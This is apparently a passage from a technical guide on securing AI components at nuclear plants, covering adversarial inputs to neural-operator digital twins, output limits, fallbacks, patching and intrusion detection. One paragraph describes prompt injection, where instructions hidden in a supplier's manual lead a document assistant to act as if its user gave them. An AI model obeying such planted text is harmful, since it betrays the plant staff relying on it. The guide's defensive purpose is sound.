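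A plausible reading that an attacker has chosen to mislead the model is harder to deal with. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested four kinds of neural network that predict the flow and pressure throughout a simulated heat exchanger. Each took 102 inputs and normally had an error of about 1.5%. The researchers looked for small input changes, within normal operating limits, that would produce large errors. Changing a single input could raise the error above 10% in every test case for three of the networks and in 87% of cases for the fourth. It could raise the error above 30% in 9% to 25% of cases, depending on the network. The largest errors, with more inputs changed, ranged from 37% to 63%.

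Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect, so testing a model only with ordinary sensor noise would miss the weakness. A common statistical check, which flags readings unusually far from their average, also missed every successful change to a single input.

The experiment assumed that the attacker could already alter sensor data, which is a large assumption at a well-protected plant. The pump monitor also works differently. It predicts each reading from the others, so one false reading would probably disagree with its neighbours and set off a false alarm. Hiding a real fault would probably require several false readings that agreed with one another. That is some protection, but not a reason to skip the test. (Attackers may also try to evade learned intrusion detectors, which have experiments of their own.)

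El-Khatib and Madani recommend adversarial training, as do Spirito and Lamb. This method adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. It works best against the kinds of alteration the developers thought to include.

An attacker can also mislead a language model by hiding instructions in a document. A model that reads the document may follow them as if they came from its user. This attack, called prompt injection, could reach a plant's document assistant through a supplier's manual, for example. Filters catch some of these instructions, but it is safer to restrict what the assistant can do. If it can only search and answer, it can't close a work order or send a file. It can still give a false answer, so engineers should read the original passage before relying on the answer.

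### Limiting the output

Some wrong answers will get through, and the plant can limit their effects with conventional logic, meaning simple rules that people write by hand and can test fully. The rules should run where the model can't change them. For the pump monitor, they might be:

- Accept only "normal" or "inspect", and treat anything else as a fault in the monitor.
- Show "no assessment" if a reading is missing, more than two minutes old or outside the sensor's range.
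- Never let "normal" cancel a fixed alarm or delay an inspection.
- If "inspect" appears more than three times in a week, have an engineer review the monitor before sending out another crew.

If a model controlled a valve, similar rules could limit how far and how fast it moved the valve. Such rules cannot catch a wrong answer within the limits, such as "normal" for a failing pump.

Hahn and colleagues explain why testing can't replace these limits. A sensor value stored as a 32-bit number can take 2³² values, so the pump monitor's 40 inputs have 2^(32 × 40) = 2^1280 possible combinations, a number with 386 digits. Most of those combinations are physically impossible, and ordinary programs have similarly many possible inputs. But when a program follows a known physical equation, an engineer can work out how it behaves between the tested points, which may not be possible for a learned model.

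For this reason Hahn and colleagues put AI versions of digital twins in their lowest category for verification. They also rated what a successful attack on each use could do, on a scale adapted from IAEA guidance:

| Use of the digital twin | Possible consequence (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Designing the plant | 4, severe |
| Autonomous control | 3, high |
| Control from the cloud | 2 to 3, moderate to high |
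| Detecting cyber intrusions | 1, limited |
| Predicting maintenance | 0, negligible |

Design is rated above autonomous control because a design error can end up inside a safety system. The rating for autonomous control assumes that independent safety systems would still work if an attacker took over the controller. Hahn and colleagues suggest that physical safety, such as a reactor design in which no control action could harm the public, may be the only protection strong enough to justify using digital twins at nuclear plants. That requirement seems too strict for a monitor that only gives advice, given that they themselves rate maintenance at zero.

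The zero depends on a person making each decision. It suits the advisory version of the pump monitor but is too low for a version that postpones inspections by itself. It also doesn't account for an intruder using the monitor to reach other systems, which Hahn and colleagues acknowledge is a danger with every digital twin. Push-based data transfer reduces that danger more than any change to the model could.

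### Keeping a fallback

A fallback is the conventional automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI component is out of service. CISA advises owners to set performance and safety thresholds for switching to the fallback, and to include in their incident plans ways to bypass or replace the AI. The fallback for the pump monitor is the existing fixed alarms and inspections.

This works only if the plant maintains its old arrangements. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to manage without it. At the pump, after two years without incident, someone might remove an alarm that seems redundant or stop training technicians to inspect the bearings. An occasional planned week without the monitor would show whether the fallback still works.

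The fallback also doesn't help until someone realises the monitor is wrong. The fixed alarms may use the same sensors as the model, in which case false readings could defeat both. A technician's inspection doesn't have that weakness, which is another reason not to let the model postpone one.

### Theft of plant data and models

An attacker may want to steal information from an AI component without disturbing it. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful for years. Sensor readings usually lose their value faster, but CISA warns that a model trained on them may retain information about them for longer. El-Khatib and Madani describe attacks that recover features of the training data by querying a model repeatedly, which could reveal how a reactor varies its power or which equipment is wearing out. Repeated queries can also let an attacker build a working copy of the model and search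 it for blind spots.

A detailed digital twin would be even more valuable to an attacker, who could rehearse an attack on it. Hahn and colleagues argue that a plant can't expect to keep one from attackers forever. The plant should therefore limit who can query its models and how often, encrypt the files, and leave out anything the model doesn't need. The pump monitor, for example, needs 40 sensor readings, so its files shouldn't include a network diagram.

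Another proposal is to make the stolen data misleading. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes altering data so that a neural network trained on it by an outsider learns the plant's behaviour incorrectly. This would be awkward for the pump monitor, because its supplier also needs accurate data to model that behaviour.

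### Vendor cloud services or on-site operation

A plant can run an AI component on its own computers or send data to a supplier that runs it in the cloud. The supplier probably has more AI specialists than the plant, gets data from similar pumps at many sites and can update its software quickly. Cloud operation is technically feasible for at least some reactors. Power Magazine reports that by mid-2023 Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University had built a digital twin of the university's small reactor, which runs in the cloud and uses machine learning to process live data. However, much less is at stake at a small teaching reactor than at a commercial plant.

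However, the plant loses control of its data. CISA notes that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government, and that cloud connections can add delays and new routes for attack. Lackner and Zarka add that even AI used only on the business side can handle sensitive or export-controlled data. The supplier might also change the model without the plant's agreement, in which case the model is no longer effectively locked. CISA suggests asking whether a product can run on site, or at least without constant access to the supplier's cloud.

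Running the model on site also has risks. The plant has to maintain the computers, patch the software and find people who understand the model. A neglected server in a locked room may be less secure than a well-run cloud service.

Running the pump monitor on site is still the better choice. Forty readings a minute come to only 57,600 a day, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. Fast updates are of little use when the plant has to test every new version before using it. The supplier can still train new versions elsewhere on a limited set of pump data and deliver them as signed files. The case for the cloud is stronger with a large language model that searches documents, because it needs expensive hardware. But a company with several plants could run an open-weight model in its own data centre and keep the documents in-house.

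## Patching the ordinary software around the model

A plant that runs its pump monitor on site also has to maintain the monitor's computer. The learned model is one file on that computer, and nearly everything else is ordinary software: an operating system, a database connection, numerical libraries and the program that displays the result. As people find security flaws in this software, suppliers issue patches to correct them. These patches don't change the learned parameters, so the plant can mostly use its existing procedure for other computers.

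That procedure is cautious. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, advises owners of control systems to weigh a patch's security benefit against uptime and safety, because a patch can change how a control program behaves. One US plant had problems after missing a patch, and another had problems after installing an update.

### Davis-Besse in 2003 and Hatch in 2008

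On 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) infected the network of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had issued a patch on 10 July 2002, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it (NRC, 2003).

The worm's traffic overloaded the site network. At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the screen that shows the plant's main safety readings together, and it was unavailable for 4 hours 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m. they lost the plant process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. Control and protection kept working, and the reactor was already shut down, according to an NRC (2003) news release. The event burdened the operators, but the NRC did not consider it significant.

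The company's firewall would have blocked the worm, but the worm came in from a consultant's company over a separate line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The NRC had warned plants about such bypasses in February 2002. The company's IT staff dealt with the warning but never told the plant's computer engineers what they had done. After the infection, Davis-Besse documented its external connections, put a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, and set up a process for reviewing and installing patches.

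A software update caused trouble at the Hatch plant in Georgia. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) reported that on 7 March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network that collected chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was supposed to keep the data on the two systems the same, but when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too.

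Unit 2, which was at full power, lost its feedwater and shut down automatically at 2:46 p.m. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records that the water in the reactor fell to about 60 inches below the gauge's zero mark. The top of the fuel is about 150 inches below that mark, so roughly 90 inches of water still covered it. Backup systems started automatically and restored the water level, although operators had to take manual control of one when its flow began to oscillate.

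The two accounts differ on whether the water level actually fell. Krebs writes that safety systems treated missing data as a fall, while the NRC's entry describes a real one. The entry dates from the day of the event, when the cause was still under investigation. The reset probably disturbed the feedwater, and the water level then dropped.

The shutdown lasted 48 hours. A control-system consultant told Krebs that replacement power costs about $1 million a day, so it would have cost about $2 million in total. A security patch that needed a restart could have had the same effect as this update, which wasn't a security patch. Company technicians already knew about the two-way link between the networks but had not yet fixed it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that a restart on one side would cause a reset on the other.

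Both plants had a technical problem and a communication problem. Much of a patch procedure consists of keeping lists and informing people because it has to address both kinds of problem.

### The patch procedure

Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, divide patching into identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying. A nuclear plant needs a few more steps, since it can't experiment on equipment that is running. For the pump monitor, the whole procedure might look like this:

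1. Keep an inventory. Staff list every program, library, driver and piece of firmware (software built into hardware) on the monitor, with its version. They also list every computer that the monitor exchanges data with, and in which direction. The supplier's software bill of materials is a good start, but staff should compare it with what is on the machine.
2. Receive advisories. A named person gets the notices from suppliers, from CISA and from the groups that maintain the libraries, and compares them with the inventory. This is the step that Davis-Besse lacked.
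3. Decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw in this installation. A flaw in a library's image-reading code matters little if the monitor never opens an image and nobody can send it one.
4. Verify where the patch came from. Staff get it through a known channel, check the supplier's digital signature and scan the media that will carry it.
5. Test it on a replica, a second computer with the same versions and settings, fed with recorded plant data. The test should include a restart and should cover the systems on the other end of each connection. At Hatch, testing the updated computer alone could have missed the problem.
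6. Schedule it. The monitor can be off for an afternoon in any week when nobody suspects trouble at the pump. A feedwater controller may have to wait for the next refuelling outage.
7. Install it. Maintenance staff should know that the monitor is off and that they are relying on the fixed alarms.
8. Confirm the result. Staff check the version number, make sure that live readings are arriving again, and run the monitor on saved data to see whether its answers have changed.
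9. Keep a way back. Before step 7, staff copy the whole installation, and they practise restoring it on the replica. Restoring the old copy also brings back the flaw, so they need another protection ready if they do it.

IEC 62443-2-3, an international technical report on patching industrial control systems, separates the supplier's approval of a patch from the owner's authorisation to install it. The supplier tests whether an operating system patch works with its product, and the owner then tests whether it works at the site. Neither can easily do the other's job, because the monitor's supplier has probably never seen the plant's historian and the plant can't examine all of the supplier's code.

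Regulatory Guide 5.71 calls for plants to correct flaws in critical digital assets and to test the corrections before installing them. The IAEA's guidance on instrumentation and control systems, Nuclear Security Series 33-T, adds that security measures should not impair safety functions. A patch that slowed a protection system's response would therefore be unacceptable even if it fixed a serious flaw. The US rule, 10 CFR 73.54, does not specify how many days a plant has to install a patch, so each plant has to justify its own timing.

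### Postponing a patch

A plant may have good reason to delay a patch, for example if the supplier hasn't approved it or installing it would require a shutdown. In the meantime, the plant can use a compensating measure, which is a protection that replaces a patch or control it can't apply. Examples include closing a port or disconnecting a device.

NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors*, an older revision of the industry's standard plan, gives a plant three options for each security control: apply it, use an alternative that protects at least as well, or show that the attack route doesn't exist. The last two require a documented analysis. By the same reasoning, postponing a patch is acceptable when installing it now would be riskier than waiting, not just less convenient, and when the plant can show that an attacker has no route to the flaw or that a compensating measure blocks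 it.

Suppose someone finds a flaw in the web page that shows the pump monitor's results, and the supplier needs six weeks to test the patch. Until then, the plant could turn off the page and have maintenance staff read the results on a screen attached to the monitor. Attackers could no longer use the flaw, but staff would have to walk to the monitor. Checking the logs more often would be a weaker measure, because it might reveal an attack but wouldn't stop one.

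If attackers can reach the flaw and no partial measure covers it, the plant should disconnect the monitor until the patch is ready. Disconnection is easy to accept for a system that only gives advice and has a working fallback. It would be much harder for a controller, which is another reason to keep learned models out of jobs the plant can't interrupt.

The record of a postponed patch should contain:

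- the flaw, the affected version and the date on which the advisory arrived;
- the reason for not installing the patch now;
- the routes by which an attacker could reach the flaw, and the evidence that the compensating measure blocks them;
- the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk;
- the date for installing the patch, and the events that would bring it forward, such as a published attack or a new network connection.

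People tend to leave out the end date for a temporary measure, and it then becomes permanent. Hatch also illustrates the risk of delay, since the company knew about the link between its networks but had not yet corrected it.

### The extra software that comes with AI

An ordinary pump alarm needs very little software, but a learned model typically comes with a machine-learning framework, several numerical libraries, a language interpreter and tools for reading data files. If the model runs on an accelerator, a processor designed for the arithmetic such models use, it also needs a driver, the accelerator's firmware and more libraries to connect the framework to the hardware. Each library may depend on others that nobody at the plant chose.

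These parts also depend on each other's versions. A patched framework may require a newer driver, which may require a newer operating system. The plant must then either make several changes to correct one flaw or leave the flaw in place. Staff should check for these dependencies on the replica before they commit to a date for the patch.

The best way to reduce patching is to install less software. Suppose the pump monitor is a small neural network with 40 inputs, 20 hidden units and 40 outputs. It has 40 × 20 + 20 + 20 × 40 + 40 = 1,660 parameters, and each assessment takes 1,600 multiplications. Any processor can do that in a fraction of a second, and the monitor has a minute for each assessment. The supplier can train the model with a large framework on its own computers and deliver a short program that only does the arithmetic for each assessment. The plant then has no accelerator, driver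 or framework to patch. This won't work for a large language model, but such a model belongs on the business network anyway.

### Library patches that change a model's answers

A patch can change a model's output even when the model file stays the same. The file holds the model's numbers, but software libraries do the arithmetic, and a patch to those libraries can change the arithmetic. Checking the model file's fingerprint won't reveal this, because the fingerprint doesn't cover the libraries.

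One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, which leads to this:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Library developers often reorder sums to make them faster, and a patch may include such a change along with the security fix. Reordering usually changes the result only slightly, but a model adds up so many numbers that these differences can accumulate.

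Changed defaults can have larger effects. Version 1.12 of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, changed the default precision of matrix multiplication on some Nvidia processors. The change made the results more precise, but a model's alarm threshold might have been set using the less precise ones. A new default in data preparation is more worrying. Suppose an old library marked a missing reading as missing, and the monitor showed "no assessment". If the new version fills the gap with the last good value, a failed sensor will appear to be working.

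To test for such effects, staff can run the same model file on the same saved readings with the old libraries and with the patched ones. The saved readings should include normal operation, start-ups, known faults, missing values and cases close to the alarm threshold. Some accelerators give slightly different results each time, so staff should first run the old version twice to measure this variation. The test cannot detect differences smaller than that. Staff also need to set a tolerance before they see the results. A change of 0.00001 °C in a predicted bearing temperature does not matter if the sensor is only accurate to half a degree.

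| What the comparison shows | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No more difference than between two runs of the old version | The patch did not affect the calculation | Accept the patch |
| Small differences everywhere, but the same assessments | Rounding | Accept it if the differences are within tolerance |
| A few changed assessments, all close to the threshold | Rounding | Have an engineer look at each one |
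| Large differences for one kind of input | A changed default or new data handling | Restore the old setting and test again, or reject the patch |

Suppose a patch changes the pump monitor's error score by at most 0.0001. Only scores within 0.0001 of the threshold can switch between "normal" and "inspect". If one assessment in 5,000 is that close, the patch could change at most about 105 of the year's 525,600 assessments. A real fault would probably push the score well past the threshold soon after, so the plant might get its warning a few minutes late. By contrast, the dead sensor in the earlier example could go unnoticed for months, although it involves only one library setting.

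If staff can't bring the model's answers back within tolerance, the plant should treat the result as a new version of the model, which needs more testing than a patch does. To make this comparison, the plant has to record the exact library versions used with each approved model. Libraries should never update automatically.

### How long patches can wait

For equipment that the plant can patch only during an outage, the waiting time is easy to work out. Suppose that flaws appear evenly through an 18-month cycle. A flaw that appears t months into the cycle waits 18 − t months for the next outage, so the average wait is

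(1/18) × ∫₀¹⁸ (18 − t) dt = 9 months.

Testing raises the average wait from nine months to 11. If the plant needs two months to test a patch, a flaw that appears in the last two months of the cycle cannot be patched during the coming outage and must wait another 18 months. This happens to one flaw in nine, which adds two months to the average.

The average number of unpatched flaws is the rate at which flaws appear multiplied by the average wait for a patch. Leaving testing aside, the average wait is nine months if outages are 18 months apart. If ten relevant flaws appear each month, the plant has 90 unpatched flaws on average and 180 just before the outage. Both figures double if flaws appear twice as often.

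AI has made people much faster at finding security flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Each flaw may lead to a patch, which any plant that uses the software then has to assess.

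Patches also help attackers. Epoch AI, a research group, says an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a working means of using it. A published patch makes the first step much easier, because comparing the old code with the new shows what was wrong. Doing this used to take rare expertise. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 exploits that gave full control of the computer.

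Attackers no longer need a restricted model for some of this work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026 for anyone to download. Mozilla publishes the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and the researchers call the time in between the patch gap. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases within that gap, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's gap is short because the browser usually updates itself, but the gap averages nine months on equipment that waits for an outage.

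When a flaw becomes public, downloadable models may not yet be able to carry out the harder exploits, but they probably will be soon. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached on cyber tasks six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. With an 18-month patching cycle, (18 − 6.5) / 18, or about 64%, of flaws would still be unpatched six and a half months after they appeared. With a four-month gap, the figure is 78%.

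These calculations use results from browsers, Windows and general tests of hacking skill. They may exaggerate the danger to an old feedwater controller, whose software an attacker would first have to obtain. The AI component is the newest software in the plant's monitoring system and the most like the software in the experiments. It usually runs on an ordinary operating system with open-source libraries, whose developers publish their fixes for anyone to read, as Mozilla does.

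This software is also the easiest part to patch. Staff can patch the pump monitor without waiting for an outage, because the plant can run without it. If they patch it once a month and spend two weeks on testing, a flaw stays unpatched for about a month on average. With ten new flaws a month, about ten are unpatched at any time instead of 90. Staff can install urgent patches within days. Much of the testing has to be automatic to keep up this pace, or staff will start skipping it and risk another incident like the one at Hatch.

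The pressure is unlikely to ease soon. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). In October so many critical flaws came out at once that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert expects the growth in known flaws to take a long time to level off (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

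### Isolation as a reason to wait

Plant engineers can reasonably reply that making an exploit easier to develop doesn't give an attacker a way to deliver it into an isolated network. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste Sector Cyberdependencies* (2015) found nothing to suggest that an attack over the internet could make a reactor malfunction and breach its containment. It judged that an attack on a plant would probably need help from someone with authorised access. It also reported that the operators of all US power reactors had committed to isolating their safety and security systems with measures such as one-way gateways.

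The events at Davis-Besse and Hatch, which seem to contradict this, both happened before the 2009 security rule and those commitments. A one-way gateway is supposed to prevent the kind of connections that caused them. For a controller behind a working gateway, isolation is therefore a good reason to delay many patches until the outage.

Isolation is a weaker reason to postpone a patch if the plant only believes that the controller is isolated. Davis-Besse had a correctly configured firewall, but a consultant's line bypassed it. A network diagram would not have shown the problem unless someone had drawn that line on it. Before a plant postpones a patch because a flaw seems unreachable, staff should trace the actual cables and inspect the traffic, then repeat the check whenever a contractor connects something.

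Attackers can also get in through people, especially during an outage, which is when Spirito and Lamb's insider got access. Plants also install most of their postponed patches during outages, often with help from visiting contractors, who bring laptops and storage devices. According to DHS, plants strictly control this equipment. Even so, anyone who carries a patch past the gateway could also bring in malware, and patching isolated controllers every week would increase that risk. For these controllers, a few large, well-tested batches of patches are probably safer than constant small changes.

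Isolation does little to protect the pump monitor if it sits outside the gateway. The monitor is still exposed to the business network, where people read email and open attachments. An attacker on that network could use an unpatched library to take over the monitor and make it report "normal". The plant should patch the monitor on the same schedule as its office computers, using the nuclear procedure, and treat isolation as a reason to delay patches only for equipment on the plant side of the gateway.

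## Setting up intrusion detection on plant networks

A plant that patches its pump monitor every month still leaves each flaw open for about a month on average, and an attacker may use a flaw that nobody has reported yet. An intrusion detector is a device or program that watches for signs of an attack and alerts someone. It can shorten the time an intruder has to use a flaw, though it doesn't close the flaw.

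### What a plant can watch

A detector can watch network traffic, host logs or process measurements. Network traffic shows which devices communicate, how often and with what commands. Host logs are a computer's records of its own activity, such as logins, running programs and changed files. Process measurements are the plant's sensor readings.

Each of these misses some attacks. An insider who replaces the model file directly on the pump monitor creates no network traffic, although the monitor's log may record the change. Industrial controllers usually have too little processing power to run their own detector, according to *A Taxonomy of Network Threats and the Effect of Current Datasets* (2018). If an intruder misuses a controller through ordinary commands, both the traffic and the logs may look normal. Zhang points out in *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Nuclear Systems using Machine Learning/Artificial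 Intelligence* that only process data can reveal a change in the process itself.

Schuster and König (2024) observe in *No Need for Details* that most research concentrates on process data, but that many sites don't have it in a clean enough form. Network traffic is easier to get, so it's usually the practical place to start.

### Why plant detectors only listen

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps at unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama stopped, and operators shut down the reactor by hand. The pumps' controllers had stopped responding. The plant's owner blamed excessive internal network traffic, according to the NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007). On-site tests confirmed that the 10-megabit network could carry enough traffic to lock up the controllers. Every device on such a network must spend time reading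 each broadcast message, even one meant for another device.

The owner never established where the traffic came from. A controller in the water purification system failed at the same moment, which may have been the cause of the excess traffic or a result of it. The NRC (2007) was confident that nobody had attacked the plant, because the control network was physically and electrically separate from any network with an outside connection. A security scanner that queries every device could overload a controller in the same way.

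Plant detectors work from a copy of the traffic. Engineers can fit a tap, which copies the signal in a cable, or have a network switch send a copy to a spare port. NIST warns that either method can affect performance, especially the spare port. Engineers also need to know how the equipment behaves when it fails. For example, a tap that loses power should still let the original traffic through. A detector on a control network should raise alarms and leave blocking to people, because automatic blocking after a false alarm could stop a genuine command to a valve.

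Detection software that runs on the plant's own computers needs more caution, because it competes with the control programs for processor time. NIST advises testing it offline first. For an isolated device of low importance, checking the logs monthly may be enough.

### Signatures and lists of permitted traffic

A signature describes a known attack, such as a sequence of bytes that a particular worm sends. A match is strong evidence of an attack and identifies which one it is. But a new attack has no signature, and because staff have to test each update and carry it past the gateway, the signatures on an isolated network are always somewhat out of date. Broader signatures catch more variants of an attack, but they also match more innocent traffic (Axelsson, 1999, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*).

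With a list of permitted traffic, staff write down what each device may do, and the detector reports everything else. Each entry names the sender, the receiver, the protocol (the format of their messages) and the allowed commands. For example, the historian may read values from the feedwater controller but never write to it. If the historian sent a write command, the detector would raise an alarm even if nobody had seen that attack before.

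Such a list would be impractical in an office, where people install new programs and visit new websites every day, but control networks change much less. Burgetová, Matoušek and Ryšavý, in *Anomaly Detection of ICS Communication Using Statistical Models*, describe industrial traffic as stable and periodic. The main weakness of a list is that it can't detect harmful use of a permitted command. For example, if the list allows an operator's workstation to change the feedwater flow, an intruder who has taken over the workstation can change it too.

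### Learned profiles of normal traffic

A learned profile replaces the handwritten list with a model of normal traffic. It can include features that a list usually leaves out, such as timing. If a controller's messages normally arrive at even intervals and start arriving irregularly, someone may be intercepting them.

A poor link can also change message timing in a way that a detector relying on timing can't distinguish from an attack. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, simulated one industrial process with wired and wireless connections. On one link, messages arrived about 46 milliseconds apart whether or not the wireless channel was disturbed, but the disturbance raised the standard deviation of the interval from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds.

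Some learned detectors also train on examples of attacks, which a plant is unlikely to have. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of having fewer examples, using recordings from a miniature gas pipeline. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, found 98.7% of attack messages after training on about 48,000 examples, but only about 44% after training on 5,000. *A False Sense of Security?* criticizes published detection rates above 99% because researchers typically test a detector on the same types of attack that they used to train it, so its performance on new types is unclear.

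### Process models and residuals

The simplest process model gives each sensor a highest and a lowest normal value. A better one uses physics. Suppose the instruments show 500 kg of feedwater entering a steam generator each second and 480 kg of steam leaving. The water inside should then increase by 20 kg a second, or 1,200 kg a minute. If the level gauge shows no change for several minutes, at least one of the three readings is probably wrong. (Engineers have to allow for fast power changes, when steam bubbles in the water can make the level misleading.)

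A learned model does the same job using relationships drawn from past data. The pump monitor already predicts each reading from the others, so the detector only has to check the residuals, the measured values minus the predicted ones.

If the model predicts a bearing temperature of 71.0 °C and the sensor reads 71.9 °C, the residual is 0.9 °C. Zhang tested a model that estimates plant signals in this way, and it detected a simulated attack soon after the malicious code ran.

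A residual of 0.9 °C could come from a worn bearing, a failing sensor or an intruder falsifying the data, so maintenance and security staff need to look at the alarm together.

### The cumulative-sum test

One large residual may be noise, while a run of moderate ones is more suspicious. The cumulative-sum test adds them up over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − k)

Here |r(t)| is the absolute value of the residual at time t, and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

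Suppose the residuals for the bearing temperature normally average 0.3 °C, and engineers choose k = 0.5 and h = 2.

| Minute | Size of residual (°C) | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.7 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
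| 7 | 0.9 | 1.3 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.7 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 2.4, alarm |

The largest single residual is 1.2 °C, so a fixed limit of 1.5 °C would have missed the change.

The allowance has to be larger than the usual residual. With k = 0.2, the sum would rise by about 0.1 a minute in normal operation and cause a false alarm roughly every 20 minutes. A larger allowance makes the test slower. With k = 0.5, a steady residual of 1.0 °C triggers the alarm after 5 minutes and one of 0.6 °C after 21 minutes, while one of 0.5 °C never triggers it. An attacker who knew k could therefore falsify the temperature by a small amount indefinitely, but half a degree wouldn't hide much as long as the other readings used in the prediction are genuine.

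### The deployment procedure

The steps below draw on NIST's 2023 guide, which NIST began revising in January 2026 (NIST, *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026).

1. Place the sensors. The usual location is between the control network and the corporate network, with others near critical devices. A plant with a one-way gateway needs sensors on both sides, because a sensor on the business side can't observe traffic between controllers. All of them should use the same clock, or staff won't be able to match events from different sensors.
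2. Record a baseline. The detector runs in a learning mode while staff collect normal traffic and measurements at full power, during power changes, in an outage and during start-up. Recording that begins a month before a refuelling outage can cover all of these in a few months. If it begins just after one, the plant may wait almost 18 months for the next.
3. Confirm that the baseline is clean. If an intruder is already on the network, the detector will treat the intruder's traffic as normal. Staff should match every connection in the recording with the inventory they keep for patching and find someone who can explain it. At Davis-Besse, this might have exposed the consultant's line before the worm used it. Running current signatures over the recording is a useful second check.
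4. Set the thresholds. Engineers run the detector on a part of the baseline that it didn't train on and choose the lowest threshold with a tolerable number of false alarms. They may need an earlier warning for equipment that takes a long time to reach.
5. Decide who receives the alarms. NIST wants OT security staff to help interpret them, because behaviour that looks like an intrusion in an office may be routine in a plant. Control room operators need to hear about an alarm if it affects what they should do next. Someone also has to decide whether to inform the regulator. The NRC's *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* describes how to categorise events for this purpose, although the agency has proposed dropping the separate reporting requirement.
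6. Rehearse the response. Staff need to practise deciding whether to disconnect a device, and who may order it. The IAEA has built a simulator of a pressurised water reactor, Asherah, for this kind of training. Liu (2026), in *Simulated nuclear facilities offer hands-on cybersecurity learning*, describes a course at Penn State in which teams use it to launch and stop simulated attacks.

It's hard to know when a baseline is long enough. When Wolsing and colleagues gave detectors less and less normal data, some worked nearly as well with half of it, while others got worse almost immediately. Performance often dropped suddenly, which suggests that one missing event can matter more than weeks of ordinary data. A plant should therefore judge a baseline more by the events it contains, such as a switch to a backup pump, than by its length.

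Outages also need their own baseline. Contractors' laptops are normal on the network during an outage, but one that appears while the plant is at full power is worth investigating. If a single baseline covers both periods, the detector won't flag the laptop at any time of year.

A short trial can't confirm a low false alarm rate. If a detector runs for 30 days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as three a month at 95% confidence, assuming false alarms occur independently.

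### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the detector decides once a minute whether the network is under attack. It makes 525,600 decisions a year, as many as the pump monitor. Suppose also that ten of those minutes contain a real attack, that the detector catches 95% of them, and that it gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other minutes. Then:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 525,590 × 0.001 ≈ 526

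share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 526) ≈ 1.8%

Staff would get about ten false alarms a week, and only one alarm in 56 would be real. This surprises most people because they judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to computer security in 1999. He imagined a small office network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. He expected people to start ignoring alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low.

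Even if the plant's detector caught all ten attack minutes, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 1.8% to 1.9%. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 would raise that share to 64% and leave about five false alarms a year.

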